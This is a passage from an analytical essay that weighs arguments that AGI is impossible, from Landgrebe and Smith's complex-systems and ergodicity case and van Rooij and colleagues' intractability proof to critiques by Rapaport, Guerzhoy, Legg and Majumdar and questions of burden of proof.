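Lucas and Penrose tried to show that people can do something no Turing machine can do. Other critics allow that some program might in principle match human intelligence, but argue that nobody could ever find it. Their reason is either that the brain is too complex for anyone to model or that no machine could learn human behaviour from examples in a realistic time.

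### The argument from complex systems

One argument of this kind comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. By AGI they mean a machine that is at least as intelligent as a human being, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They believe that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow. Their argument, slightly simplified, is as follows:

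1. To build an AGI, engineers would need technology with an intelligence at least comparable to ours.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system, meaning the brain and nervous system, in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
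6. Therefore, an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than complicated. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. A complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own make-up, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. Turbulent water is one of the simplest examples.

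Landgrebe and Smith hold that everything, including the mind, obeys the laws of physics, and their argument does not depend on an immaterial soul or on hypercomputation. They claim that nobody can obtain the equations for a brain's behaviour, not that the behaviour would be uncomputable if somebody knew them. They nevertheless hold that mathematics itself rules out AGI, as it rules out a general method for solving the halting problem. They distinguish this strong sense of "impossible" from what is impossible with today's technology and from what would break the laws of physics.

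### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the formal part of their case on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. For a quantity *X*, this means that

(*X*<sub>1</sub> + *X*<sub>2</sub> + … + *X*<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n* → E[*X*]

as *n* grows. The left side is the average of the values observed in one run, and E[*X*] is the average over all possible runs.

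Their everyday example is an idealised bottle of water at rest. Each molecule eventually wanders through the whole bottle, so watching one molecule for long enough would show how all of them are distributed. Heating or shaking the bottle destroys this property.

Equivalently, a process is ergodic if every region of states that it can neither enter nor leave has a probability of 0 or 1. Suppose a bag contains two biased coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. You draw a coin at random and toss it forever. The runs that use the first coin form such a region, with a probability of one half, so the process is not ergodic. Averaged over all possible runs, half of the tosses are heads, but in any single run the proportion settles at either 90% or 10%.

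Landgrebe and Smith take another example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. A player who starts with £100 and plays two rounds has four equally likely results:

| First round | Second round | Final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| win | win | £225 |
| win | loss | £90 |
| loss | win | £90 |
| loss | loss | £36 |

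The average is £110.25, or 5% growth a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. Yet three of the four players have lost money. A player who wins as often as they lose multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or by √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

After 100 rounds the average wealth is about £13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 pence. A few very lucky players account for the high average, and only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. The average growth across all players is therefore a very poor forecast of what will happen to any one of them.

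### From past data to future situations

Landgrebe and Smith think that machine learning depends on a similar mistake. In supervised learning, an engineer gives a program many examples of inputs *x* with correct outputs *y*. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the program, *f*, to make its average error on those examples as small as possible:

(1/*n*) × [*ℓ*(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *y*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *ℓ*(*f*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>), *y*<sub>*n*</sub>)]

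Here *ℓ* measures how wrong each answer is. The engineer hopes that a small average error on the examples will mean a small error on new cases. Statistical theory supports this hope if the examples and the new cases come from the same probability distribution. A new bridge can change the distribution of a town's traffic, so a program that learned to predict traffic from last year's records may fail after the bridge opens, even if it fitted those records well.

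Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, so a machine will always meet some situations that its training data did not represent. Conversation is one of their main examples, because speakers change the context and their own intentions as they talk. They conclude that no sample of past human behaviour could be adequate training data.

But a process can be non-ergodic and still be easy to learn about. If someone tosses one of the two coins ten times and sees nine heads, the odds are more than 40 million to one that they have the coin that favours heads, and they can use this to predict later tosses. The gamble is also easy to learn, because the two factors, 1.5 and 0.6, turn up equally often in any long run. If the rules allowed partial stakes, a player who knew this could stake a quarter of their wealth each time, which would multiply their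 wealth by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss. One win and one loss would then leave them 1.25% richer. Conversely, an ergodic process can surprise a learner if it takes a very long time to pass through all its states.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, because these lack its recurrent patterns. Their argument therefore depends on human life having too few recurrent patterns to learn from. That is hard to accept for the tasks that define machine intelligence in this report, because languages have grammar, diseases have typical symptoms, and lawyers reuse clauses in thousands of contracts.

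Lacking a guarantee of success also doesn't make failure certain. The add-one machine works on numbers that nobody has ever written down. A program that learned the rule for carrying from three-digit examples would also get fifty-digit numbers right, although these come from a completely different distribution. Whether a change of circumstances matters depends on what the program has learned. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on any sequence of tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes) that their training data did not contain. Taken literally, this means machines would fail on almost any message longer than a few sentences, because nearly every such message is new.

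### Whether brains could learn

A child also learns only from past experience, and adult life contains situations that no child has met. If learning from the past could not prepare a learner for an open future, it could not prepare people either. Yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence.

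"Without any preparation" is an exaggeration, since surgeons train for years and nobody can read an unfamiliar script at first sight. But people do cope with much that is new to them, because they inherit useful brain structures from evolution, keep learning all their lives, and can apply general principles to unfamiliar cases. Evolution does not remove the difficulty, because it too shaped the brain in past environments, where nobody drove or did calculus. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they have to explain people's success by physical processes in the brain. The world's unpredictability therefore cannot by itself show that a machine must fail where a brain succeeds.

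They can reply that a brain does not run a mathematical model, whereas a computer can only run such models. The argument then depends on the claim that engineers need a model that predicts the brain's behaviour, and no longer on the environment.

Engineers often build things whose behaviour they cannot predict in detail. Turing wrote in 1950 that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", often because he had not worked out what his own assumptions implied. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to the false idea that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can know every instruction in a program and still have to run it to find out what it does. An engineer might therefore build an intelligent program without being able to predict its behaviour.

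### Their objections to simulation

Defenders of machine intelligence sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, proved in 1989. A neural network is a program made of simple units that pass numbers to one another. The theorem shows that a network with a single intermediate layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer has enough units. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, that it covers only a fixed set of inputs, and that it presupposes a stable function to approximate. They are right that the theorem provides no method of finding the network. Computational universality has the same limitation, since a universal computer can run any program, given enough memory, but its universality provides no method of finding the right one.

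They also raise three objections to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain. The first is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, and physicists have only incomplete models of nature. This is true, but the argument requires the principle to hold only approximately, and only for the brain processes that affect performance.

Their second objection is that nobody could obtain the data. A simulation based on quantum theory would require the brain's Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for its energy, which determines how it changes over time. It would also require the initial state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and of the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Even if a laboratory could measure a billion particles a second, it would need about three billion years to measure them all, and the brain would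 have changed long before then.

A model at the level of neurons would have far fewer parts, however, since the brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 10<sup>14</sup> or 10<sup>15</sup> connections. Engineers would also not have to reproduce any particular person's brain. Whether a neuron-level model would be good enough is an open question, but the figure of 10<sup>26</sup> does not settle it.

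The third objection is that even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single trajectory of a non-ergodic system, and so would not predict what happens in an open environment. But brains do not predict that either. If a simulated brain responded to new sights and sounds as an intelligent person would, it would be intelligent in the relevant sense, whether or not it could make such predictions.

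### Impossible, or beyond present mathematics?

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, accuses Landgrebe and Smith of confusing two meanings of "cannot". William Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. He separates these claims:

- Epistemic Cannot: there are no currently known mathematical methods for modelling complex systems.
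- Logical Cannot: there cannot be any other mathematical methods for modelling them.

Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith's evidence supports only the Epistemic Cannot, while their conclusion needs the Logical Cannot. They reject the assumption that somebody has a good model of the brain, but they do not derive a contradiction from it, as logicians did from the assumption that a machine solves the halting problem. In their book they say that the necessary mathematics would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that it would never come. Rapaport replies that this is an appeal to authority, and that people before Newton could have dismissed modern physics in the same way.

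He also notices that Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining complex systems as systems that nobody can model well enough to predict. This makes their fourth premise nearly true by definition, but it also makes it much less obvious that human thinking is a complex system. Stefan Thurner and his colleagues, whose textbook Landgrebe and Smith rely on, explicitly deny that complex systems are incomprehensible and even describe them as algorithmic.

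Rapaport also replies that intelligence may not require a perfect model. He compares Landgrebe and Smith's argument to a claim that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. They want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers fall far short of that. They count a machine as failing if it misses a pun or misjudges a cry for help, but people do both. Every model leaves something out, and this can be an advantage. A balloonist who knows the temperature and pressure of the gas can fly without knowing where each atom is, and would only find the extra detail distracting.

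Landgrebe and Smith object that the results of imperfect models deviate exponentially from reality. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day, for example, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about ten days. However, a weather simulation that no longer matches the real weather still produces plausible storms and sunny spells. Similarly, an intelligent machine would need to behave sensibly, but it wouldn't need to predict what a particular person would do.

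So I think Landgrebe and Smith have not shown AGI to be mathematically impossible. Their 2026 paper even describes their claim as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the right models, which they say is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. They could still be right that nobody will ever build AGI, but that is a forecast about research, and further discoveries might overturn it.

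### Turing's wager

A model of the brain might also come from observing how people behave. Turing's program on the Manchester computer, which answered one sixteen-figure number with another, suggests how hard this could be. *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager* (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017) applies his challenge to neuroscience, arguing that if an investigator could not work out a short program from its replies within a thousand years, a complete mathematical description of the brain must be much further away.

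The number of possible programs is certainly enormous. If each of the program's 1,000 units of storage held one binary digit, there would be 2<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>275</sup> years to try them all.

But anyone with access to the Manchester computer's memory could have read the program. Thwaites and colleagues agree that measurements inside the brain narrow the search in a similar way, but they think far too many possibilities remain for faster computers and better scanners to make much difference. They recommend modelling particular processes with medical or technical uses, and looking for basic principles of how the brain works. They also say the wager shows that brain modelling is time-consuming, not impossible.

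Turing himself used the example to defend machine intelligence. He was answering people who argued that human beings cannot be machines because no complete set of rules describes their behaviour. His program followed definite rules that an observer could not discover, so failure to find the rules of human behaviour would not show that there are none. Thwaites and colleagues end their article with his remark that we could never say "We have searched enough." In Turing's paper the quotation continues, "There are no such laws," so he was warning against concluding that the laws do not exist.

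### Learning human behaviour from examples

Turing's challenge has a mathematical counterpart in the theory of learning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that learning to behave like a human from examples is intractable. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they dispute that engineers will inevitably find one soon.

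They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*<sub>*s*</sub>] ≥ |*B*<sub>*s*</sub>| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

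Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*<sub>*s*</sub> is the set of human-like behaviours in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by choosing a behaviour at random. The term *ε*(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

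This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, of which 256 are human-like in each situation, and the margin is 1/*n*. Random choice succeeds 25% of the time. If a description takes 1,000 binary digits, Dr Ingenia's program only has to succeed 25.1% of the time. She does not have to find such a program reliably, as long as her chance of finding one is not negligible.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the task is nevertheless NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a row of a truth table in which a given formula is true. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A method that takes *n*² steps is fast, but checking all 2<sup>*n*</sup> rows of a truth table is not. Most computer scientists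 believe that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, but nobody has proved it.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. The input is a source of examples, each a string of binary digits with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to find out which.

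If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If a perfect program existed, her method would very probably find a program that beat chance. If no short program could beat chance, none of her programs would. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, she cannot have such a method.

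Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system that engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They also argue that engineers could not get round the result by having systems learn one ability at a time, because combining the parts would then be intractable.

### An assumption about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the examples in the proof need not involve human beings. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples from human behaviour, but their proof requires Dr Ingenia's method to work on the examples from *any* Perfect-vs-Chance problem. A method that learned human behaviour quickly might fail on those, and so be no help in solving Perfect-vs-Chance.

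The proof holds if the learning method must work for every source of examples, but it then shows only that some simple functions are too hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Turing's number program may be one of them. To reach the conclusion about AGI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One could replace human behaviour with ImageNet labels in the proof without changing its mathematics and conclude that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs. Yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also rule out the easy task of learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

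A problem can be hard in general even if many of its cases are easy. It is NP-hard to determine whether the variables in an arbitrary list of conditions can be set to true or false so that every condition is satisfied, but there is a fast method if each condition involves at most two variables. Rapaport makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of places. It is also NP-hard, yet David Applegate and his colleagues found a route through one set of 85,900 points and proved that no other was shorter.

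Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data and asked little of her. Guerzhoy replies that these assumptions made her task easier, but that requiring her method to work on arbitrary data made it harder, so the result is not a lower bound.

The theorem restricts its data to examples that a fast program can generate, but this does not help much, because fast programs can generate plenty of things that no person would say or do. A better repair might start from the fact that people with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, including those used in secret codes. Some human behaviour would then be as hard to learn as any function. But if the examples include the instructions and the working, a machine may be able to learn the steps. If they leave out a secret key, neither the machine nor another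 person could predict the coded message. A repaired proof would have to show that some human behaviour is both important for intelligence and unlearnable from realistic data.

It would also have to take account of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some patterns over others. No learner does best on every possible source of data, but one with a suitable bias can do very well on a particular kind. The network that learned ImageNet looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs because an object can appear anywhere. Children also have inherited biases, and they learn to talk and behave like the people around them from far messier examples than Dr Ingenia's. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain is a computational system that manages this in a few years. Their theorem cannot rule out a machine with equally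 suitable biases unless it also explains how children succeed.

Guerzhoy does not claim that engineers will find such biases, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Even a repaired version of their proof might not rule out machine intelligence as defined here, because it concerns imitating human behaviour. A chess program can play better than any person and still fail to imitate human play, because it often chooses moves that no person would consider.

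## Who bears the burden of proof

The arguments from Gödel's theorem and from complexity do not prove that machine intelligence is impossible, and the argument from simulating the brain relies on unproven claims about physics. Each side therefore tends to say that the other should produce the proof. In a dispute, the side with the burden of proof has to give reasons, and if it fails, the other side wins by default. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears the burden, so a court acquits a defendant whose guilt remains in doubt, even though the acquittal does not prove innocence.

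### Rapaport's argument

Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, places the burden on those who say that machines will never match human intelligence. He wrote the draft as the "yes" half of a planned debate book, in which the logician Selmer Bringsjord was to argue "no". In outline, he reasons as follows:

1. AI is the study of how much of cognition is computable, where cognition includes perceiving, reasoning, learning and using language.
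2. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a mathematical or logical argument can show that some part of cognition is not computable.
3. No such argument has won general acceptance, as the proof about the halting problem has.
4. There is therefore no known logical reason to think that AI will fail.

Rapaport distinguishes two ways AI could fail. It would fail "catastrophically" if no aspect of cognition were computable, but he thinks programs that play chess, prove theorems and recognise objects already rule this out. It would fail less badly if one essential aspect were not computable. The only aspect he accepts might not be computable is conscious experience, which a machine may not need in order to match human performance.

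Rapaport deliberately sets aside physical limits, though his own chess example shows how severe they can be. A perfect way to play chess exists, just as it does for noughts and crosses, but the full tree of possible moves would take more space and time than the universe contains. Computers play chess very well using heuristics, methods that solve an easier, related problem well enough. Rapaport accepts that researchers might similarly show that all of cognition is computable and still never build a machine that has all of it, and that people might run out of ingenuity, time or money.

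He nevertheless ends his final summary by claiming that there is "no reason to believe that AI will not succeed". This does not follow from the fourth step, which is only about logical reasons. For example, we have no logical reason to think that engineers will never build a bridge from Ireland to Newfoundland, but we have plenty of other reasons.

The second step also misdescribes what critics need, which is both a proof that no Turing machine can compute some function and evidence that people can compute it. Such a proof already exists for the halting problem, so critics lack only the evidence about people, which could come from neuroscience without any new theorem.

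Rapaport himself also points out that "cognition" is an informal word, whereas mathematicians can prove theorems only about things they have defined exactly. He concludes that nobody could prove mathematically that cognition as such is not computable, for much the same reason that nobody can formally prove the Church-Turing thesis. A critic would first have to define some essential part of cognition exactly. But if nobody could have supplied the proof Rapaport asks for, its absence is unsurprising. The same vagueness prevents his own side from proving that cognition *is* computable.

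His position is stronger when he calls the computability of cognition a working hypothesis. Researchers can adopt a working hypothesis without first proving it, to find out how much they can learn from it, and it may be useful even if it is false. Hilbert called his belief that every mathematical problem can be settled "a powerful incentive to the worker". His search for a decision method led to the theory of computation, although no such method exists.

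### The "algorithm of the gaps"

The engineer Eric Holloway criticised this kind of default in a 2019 Mind Matters essay, *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Possible! Really…?* He begins with an argument for machine intelligence. As far as we know, he writes, the physical world is finite and made of discrete parts, so some program can print a complete description of everything a person says and does. Like the table of every conversation, this argument relies on finiteness and does not assume that the mind is physical.

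Such a program might only print a stored record, which Holloway thinks would make it no more intelligent than a video recording. He expects an intelligent program to be much shorter than the record of behaviour it produces. Only some strings have a shorter description, so a program that short may not exist. He grants that its existence may still seem the best hypothesis.

He complains that nobody can test every possible program, so supporters of machine intelligence can always say that the right one has not been found yet. He calls this an "algorithm of the gaps". The phrase echoes "God of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained.

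He illustrates the complaint with the equation 3 + *x* = 1. A "positive realist" insists that some positive whole number solves it. Mathematicians have searched for years without finding one, but the positive realist replies that nobody has refuted his theory. He adds that all research should go into confirming it, because negative numbers cannot physically exist and studying them might lead people to accept non-physical things. Then a nonconformist mathematician subtracts 3 from both sides and gets *x* = −2.

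The parody fairly represents anyone who thinks an unrefuted hypothesis deserves everybody's efforts. But the nonconformist wins by producing a proof, so the story does not help a critic of machine intelligence who lacks one. Holloway accepts this and tries to supply a proof. He argues that if human beings can solve the halting problem, no program can reproduce the human mind. As evidence that they can solve it, he says that programmers reliably choose programs they know will halt.

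Programmers cannot tell for every program whether it halts, but Holloway replies that the full table of halting answers can remain uncomputable even after infinitely many entries are deleted. Whether it does depends on which entries are deleted. Suppose we keep only programs in which each loop runs a number of times fixed before the loop starts. All of these halt, so a machine can answer correctly every time by printing "halts". Programmers often deliberately write programs whose halting is about as easy to see. Holloway would have to show that programmers can also settle a range of cases that no single machine can settle.

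Holloway offers two other pieces of evidence. The first is that nobody had completely automated programming when he wrote. This has the same weakness as the positive realist's reasoning, because it treats the results of the search so far as final. The second is the history of human invention, combined with a theorem by the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Holloway takes the theorem to imply that a program cannot generate information not already written into it. But a program can take in information from the world, as people do, and can derive results its author never thought of, as a program that lists the theorems of set theory does.

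Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, reject another version of the default, which holds that we cannot rule out machines achieving intelligence because they perform operations similar to those of the human mind. They are right, because being unable to rule something out does not establish that it is possible. However, they agree that a computer could emulate the mind if the mind were just a machine, and that success would then be "just a matter of time". This concedes more than they need to, since a suitable program could exist without anyone ever finding it. It also means they have to show that the mind is not a machine, which they try to do with their argument about complex systems.

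Rapaport reports that Smith compared one optimist about AI to people who defend perpetual motion machines. Rapaport replies that there are independent arguments against perpetual motion, but that whether there are any against AI is the question under debate. Critics of machine intelligence have no law comparable to the conservation of energy, which physicists have tested for well over a century and can use to dismiss a new design for a perpetual motion machine without examining it.

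### Leibniz's presumption of possibility

The idea that something counts as possible until someone shows otherwise is much older than computers. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who had trained as a lawyer, defended it in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704. He held that we may presume any being possible, above all God, until someone proves the contrary. In law, a presumption is a conclusion that a court accepts until someone produces evidence against it.

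Leibniz wanted the presumption of possibility for a proof that God exists. The proof treats God as a necessary being, one that could not have failed to exist. Leibniz thought that earlier versions showed only that such a being exists *if* it is possible. By presuming that it is possible, he could conclude that it exists.

The standard difficulty is that the same rule supports the opposite conclusion. A necessary being exists either in every possible situation or in none, so if we presume that one is possible, it follows that one actually exists. But we could equally well presume that a situation without any necessary being is possible, and then it follows that a necessary being is impossible. Nobody has refuted either presumption, and they cannot both be true, so the rule does not tell us which to accept.

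For most things, presumptions of possibility do not conflict in this way. It is possible that a gold mountain exists and possible that none does. Similarly, a world with intelligent computers and a world without them are both logically possible. Presuming that intelligent computers are possible is therefore harmless, but it establishes very little, since accelerating Turing machines are logically possible too.

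The same conflict arises when we ask whether a particular human ability is computable. Suppose someone specifies the ability exactly, as a function *f*. Whether some Turing machine computes *f* is then a mathematical question, and its answer could not have been different. "Perhaps *f* is computable" and "perhaps *f* is not computable" may both be reasonable to say, but they express only our ignorance. We cannot turn either into a mathematical fact by presuming it.

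Claims about physical possibility can also conflict. One person may presume that the laws of nature allow a digital computer to match human thinking. Another may presume that they allow people to think using a process that no digital computer can imitate. If people do think that way, and their performance depends on it, the first presumption is false. The rule does not favour either person, but the first has better evidence, since brains are made of ordinary matter and nobody has found a non-computable process in them.

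### The charge of vitalism

Another way to place the burden on critics is to compare them with vitalists. Vitalism is the theory that living things contain a non-physical ingredient that makes them alive. Biologists abandoned it as they learned to explain life by chemistry. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made the comparison in the last chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008). He was answering the objection that humans have something mysterious that machines must lack, such as a non-physical consciousness. He called such objections "a form of vitalism", based on "nothing but our own feelings of specialness". He admitted that nobody can rule out a mysterious ingredient until someone builds an intelligent machine without one.

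Rapaport makes a similar comparison and quotes a passage that Leibniz wrote in 1714. Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until people could walk around inside it, as they would in a mill. They would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that could explain a perception. Leibniz had himself designed a calculating machine. Visitors inside an enlarged version of it would see turning wheels but no sums or products, yet the machine would still add and multiply. The mill passage may raise a real question about how matter could have experiences, but it gives no reason to think that a machine could not perform intellectual tasks.

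The charge of vitalism is fair against anyone who says that people have something special without explaining what it is or how it improves their performance. It does not apply to Penrose, who suggests a physical process and gives a mathematical argument for it, or to Landgrebe and Smith, who believe that the mind obeys the laws of physics. Vitalism lost because biologists and chemists explained digestion, reproduction and other processes one by one, not because its supporters had the burden of proof. This history gives us some reason to expect a similar explanation of thought, but somebody still has to find it.

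### Three different conclusions

People who agree that nobody has proved machine intelligence impossible often go on to claim more than this. At least three conclusions are in use:

| Conclusion | What its defender has to show |
|---|---|
| Nobody has shown that machine intelligence is impossible. | Every proposed proof fails. |
| Machine intelligence is probably possible. | There is positive evidence for it, and the evidence concerns the kind of possibility claimed. |
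| Machine intelligence is likely enough that people should prepare for it. | The chance is more than negligible within a period people can plan for, the consequences would be serious, and preparation would do enough good to justify its cost. |

The first conclusion is about what people know, so it can be true even of something impossible. For about two thousand years, geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. In 1836 nobody had shown that this was impossible, even though it was, as Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837.

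Rapaport aims at the second conclusion when he says in a heading that intelligence is "probably" computable. The lack of a proof against him is not enough to support this, but he also points to AI's successes with particular aspects of cognition. Stuart Dreyfus, a critic of AI, compared such successes to climbing a tree in the hope of reaching the moon. Rapaport accepts that researchers need to show they are doing more than this. To do so, they have to explain why success at some tasks is evidence about the remaining ones. Even then, they would have shown only that intelligence is probably computable, and anyone who expects a working machine must also estimate the resources it would need.

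Legg argues for the third conclusion. His stated aim is to show that the possibility of intelligent machines in a reasonable time frame "cannot be completely discounted". He adds that even a small probability would be a reason to start thinking seriously about them, because a superintelligent machine would have immense consequences. This argument does not require machine intelligence to be more likely than not, just as most people who insure their houses against fire don't expect one.

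But the third conclusion does not follow merely because we cannot rule something out. Nobody can completely rule out an alien invasion next year, and the consequences would be immense, but no government should spend much defending against one. Legg therefore needs reasons to think the probability is high enough to matter, and he offers several.

One concerns computing power. He roughly estimated that the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second by multiplying 10<sup>14</sup> connections in the cerebral cortex by a firing rate of 100 times a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2008 managed about 10<sup>15</sup>. If his estimate was 100 times too low, he wrote, a fast enough machine would be about ten years away. A supercomputer officially passed 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in 2022, a few years later than that. The forecast was useful because people could check it, although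 a fast computer is no help without the right program.

Another argument concerns the brain's physical limits. Legg put the brain's power use at about 25 watts, while a large supercomputer in 2008 could use 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 75 metres a second, and by Legg's figures a wire on a microchip carries them about 4 million times faster. He concludes that if the brain is essentially a machine, it is certainly not the most intelligent machine that could exist. This supports his claim about the consequences more than his claim about the probability. He acknowledges that people might still be unable to design a more intelligent machine.

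Predicting slow progress is not enough to refute the third conclusion. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a parody of arguments against machine intelligence, gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human being. It does not defend the weaker claim that such machines are unlikely to arrive soon. According to a footnote, this is because many of the academics who worry about them already seem to accept that claim. Likewise, someone can expect machine intelligence to take decades and still think that people should prepare. To refute this view, a critic would have to show that the chance of machine intelligence is negligible, that the consequences would be minor, or that preparing now would be a waste.

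### Stating the claim first

Nobody can be expected to prove a claim until its meaning is clear. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that claims about AGI are often unclear. He says they must specify a family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how to measure performance, and what resources the machine may use. Without these details, he writes, strong claims about AGI are "not false but undefined".

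He measures generality by a machine's average performance across the chosen tasks. Suppose that there are only two kinds of task, drafting contracts and reading X-rays, and that a machine and a person score as follows out of 100:

| | Contracts | X-rays | Average if 90% of tasks are contracts | Average if 50% are contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 40 | 89.5 | 67.5 |
| Person | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

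The machine does better than the person on the first mix of tasks and worse on the second. Without knowing the mix, we cannot say whether it matches human performance on average.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop counting as an AGI. In this example, the machine beats the person if 73% of the tasks are contracts, but not if 72% are. Its average falls only from 80.15 to 79.6, so it is almost exactly as useful as before. The sudden change comes from the sharp cut-off, not from a collapse in the machine's abilities.

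No digital machine can be general in the sense of doing well at every conceivable task. Legg gives a simple proof for machines that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any such machine, we can build a sequence one digit at a time by always choosing the digit it did not predict, and showing it that digit before it predicts the next. The machine will be wrong every time, although another program could produce the whole sequence by running the machine and reversing each prediction. Impossibility is therefore easy to prove if "general" means "good at everything", but people are not general in that sense either.

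A more common definition of AGI is the ability to perform any intellectual task that a human can. Majumdar objects that people differ too much in their abilities, education and access to tools for "human-level" to be an exact standard. A writer in The Hinternet used the common definition to argue that AGI is impossible, but later decided that its defenders mean a system that can *learn* to perform any such task. An AGI would not have to know Karakalpak, a language spoken in Uzbekistan, as long as it could learn it. This is a fairer comparison, since nobody speaks every language.

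Majumdar is right that "human-level" is inexact, but an inexact term can still have clear cases. "Healthy" has no sharp boundary, yet doctors can usually tell a healthy person from a dying one. We can also make "human-level" more exact by listing the tasks, choosing which people to compare the machine with, and setting limits on time and equipment. A machine that did as well as qualified professionals at every task on a long and varied list would be intelligent by any reasonable standard of performance. Those who say that AGI is impossible need to be equally specific, because otherwise they can defend their claim by adding a harder task whenever a machine succeeds.

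Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly determine, for every system, whether it is an AGI. As with the halting problem, this rules out a general method, but people can still gather evidence about a particular machine. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a group of academics argues that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current AI systems already provide. Whether or not they are right about current systems, it would be unfair to require a machine to supply a proof of its intelligence that no human could supply of their own.

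## How much a missing impossibility proof counts as evidence

Nobody has produced an accepted proof that machine intelligence is impossible. This may be evidence that machine intelligence is possible, though it does not settle who has the burden of proof. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely somebody would be to have found a proof by now if machine intelligence were impossible.

### When a failed search is evidence

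An argument from ignorance concludes that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false, or false because nobody has shown it to be true. John Locke named it *argumentum ad ignorantiam* in the seventeenth century, and logic textbooks usually list it as a fallacy.

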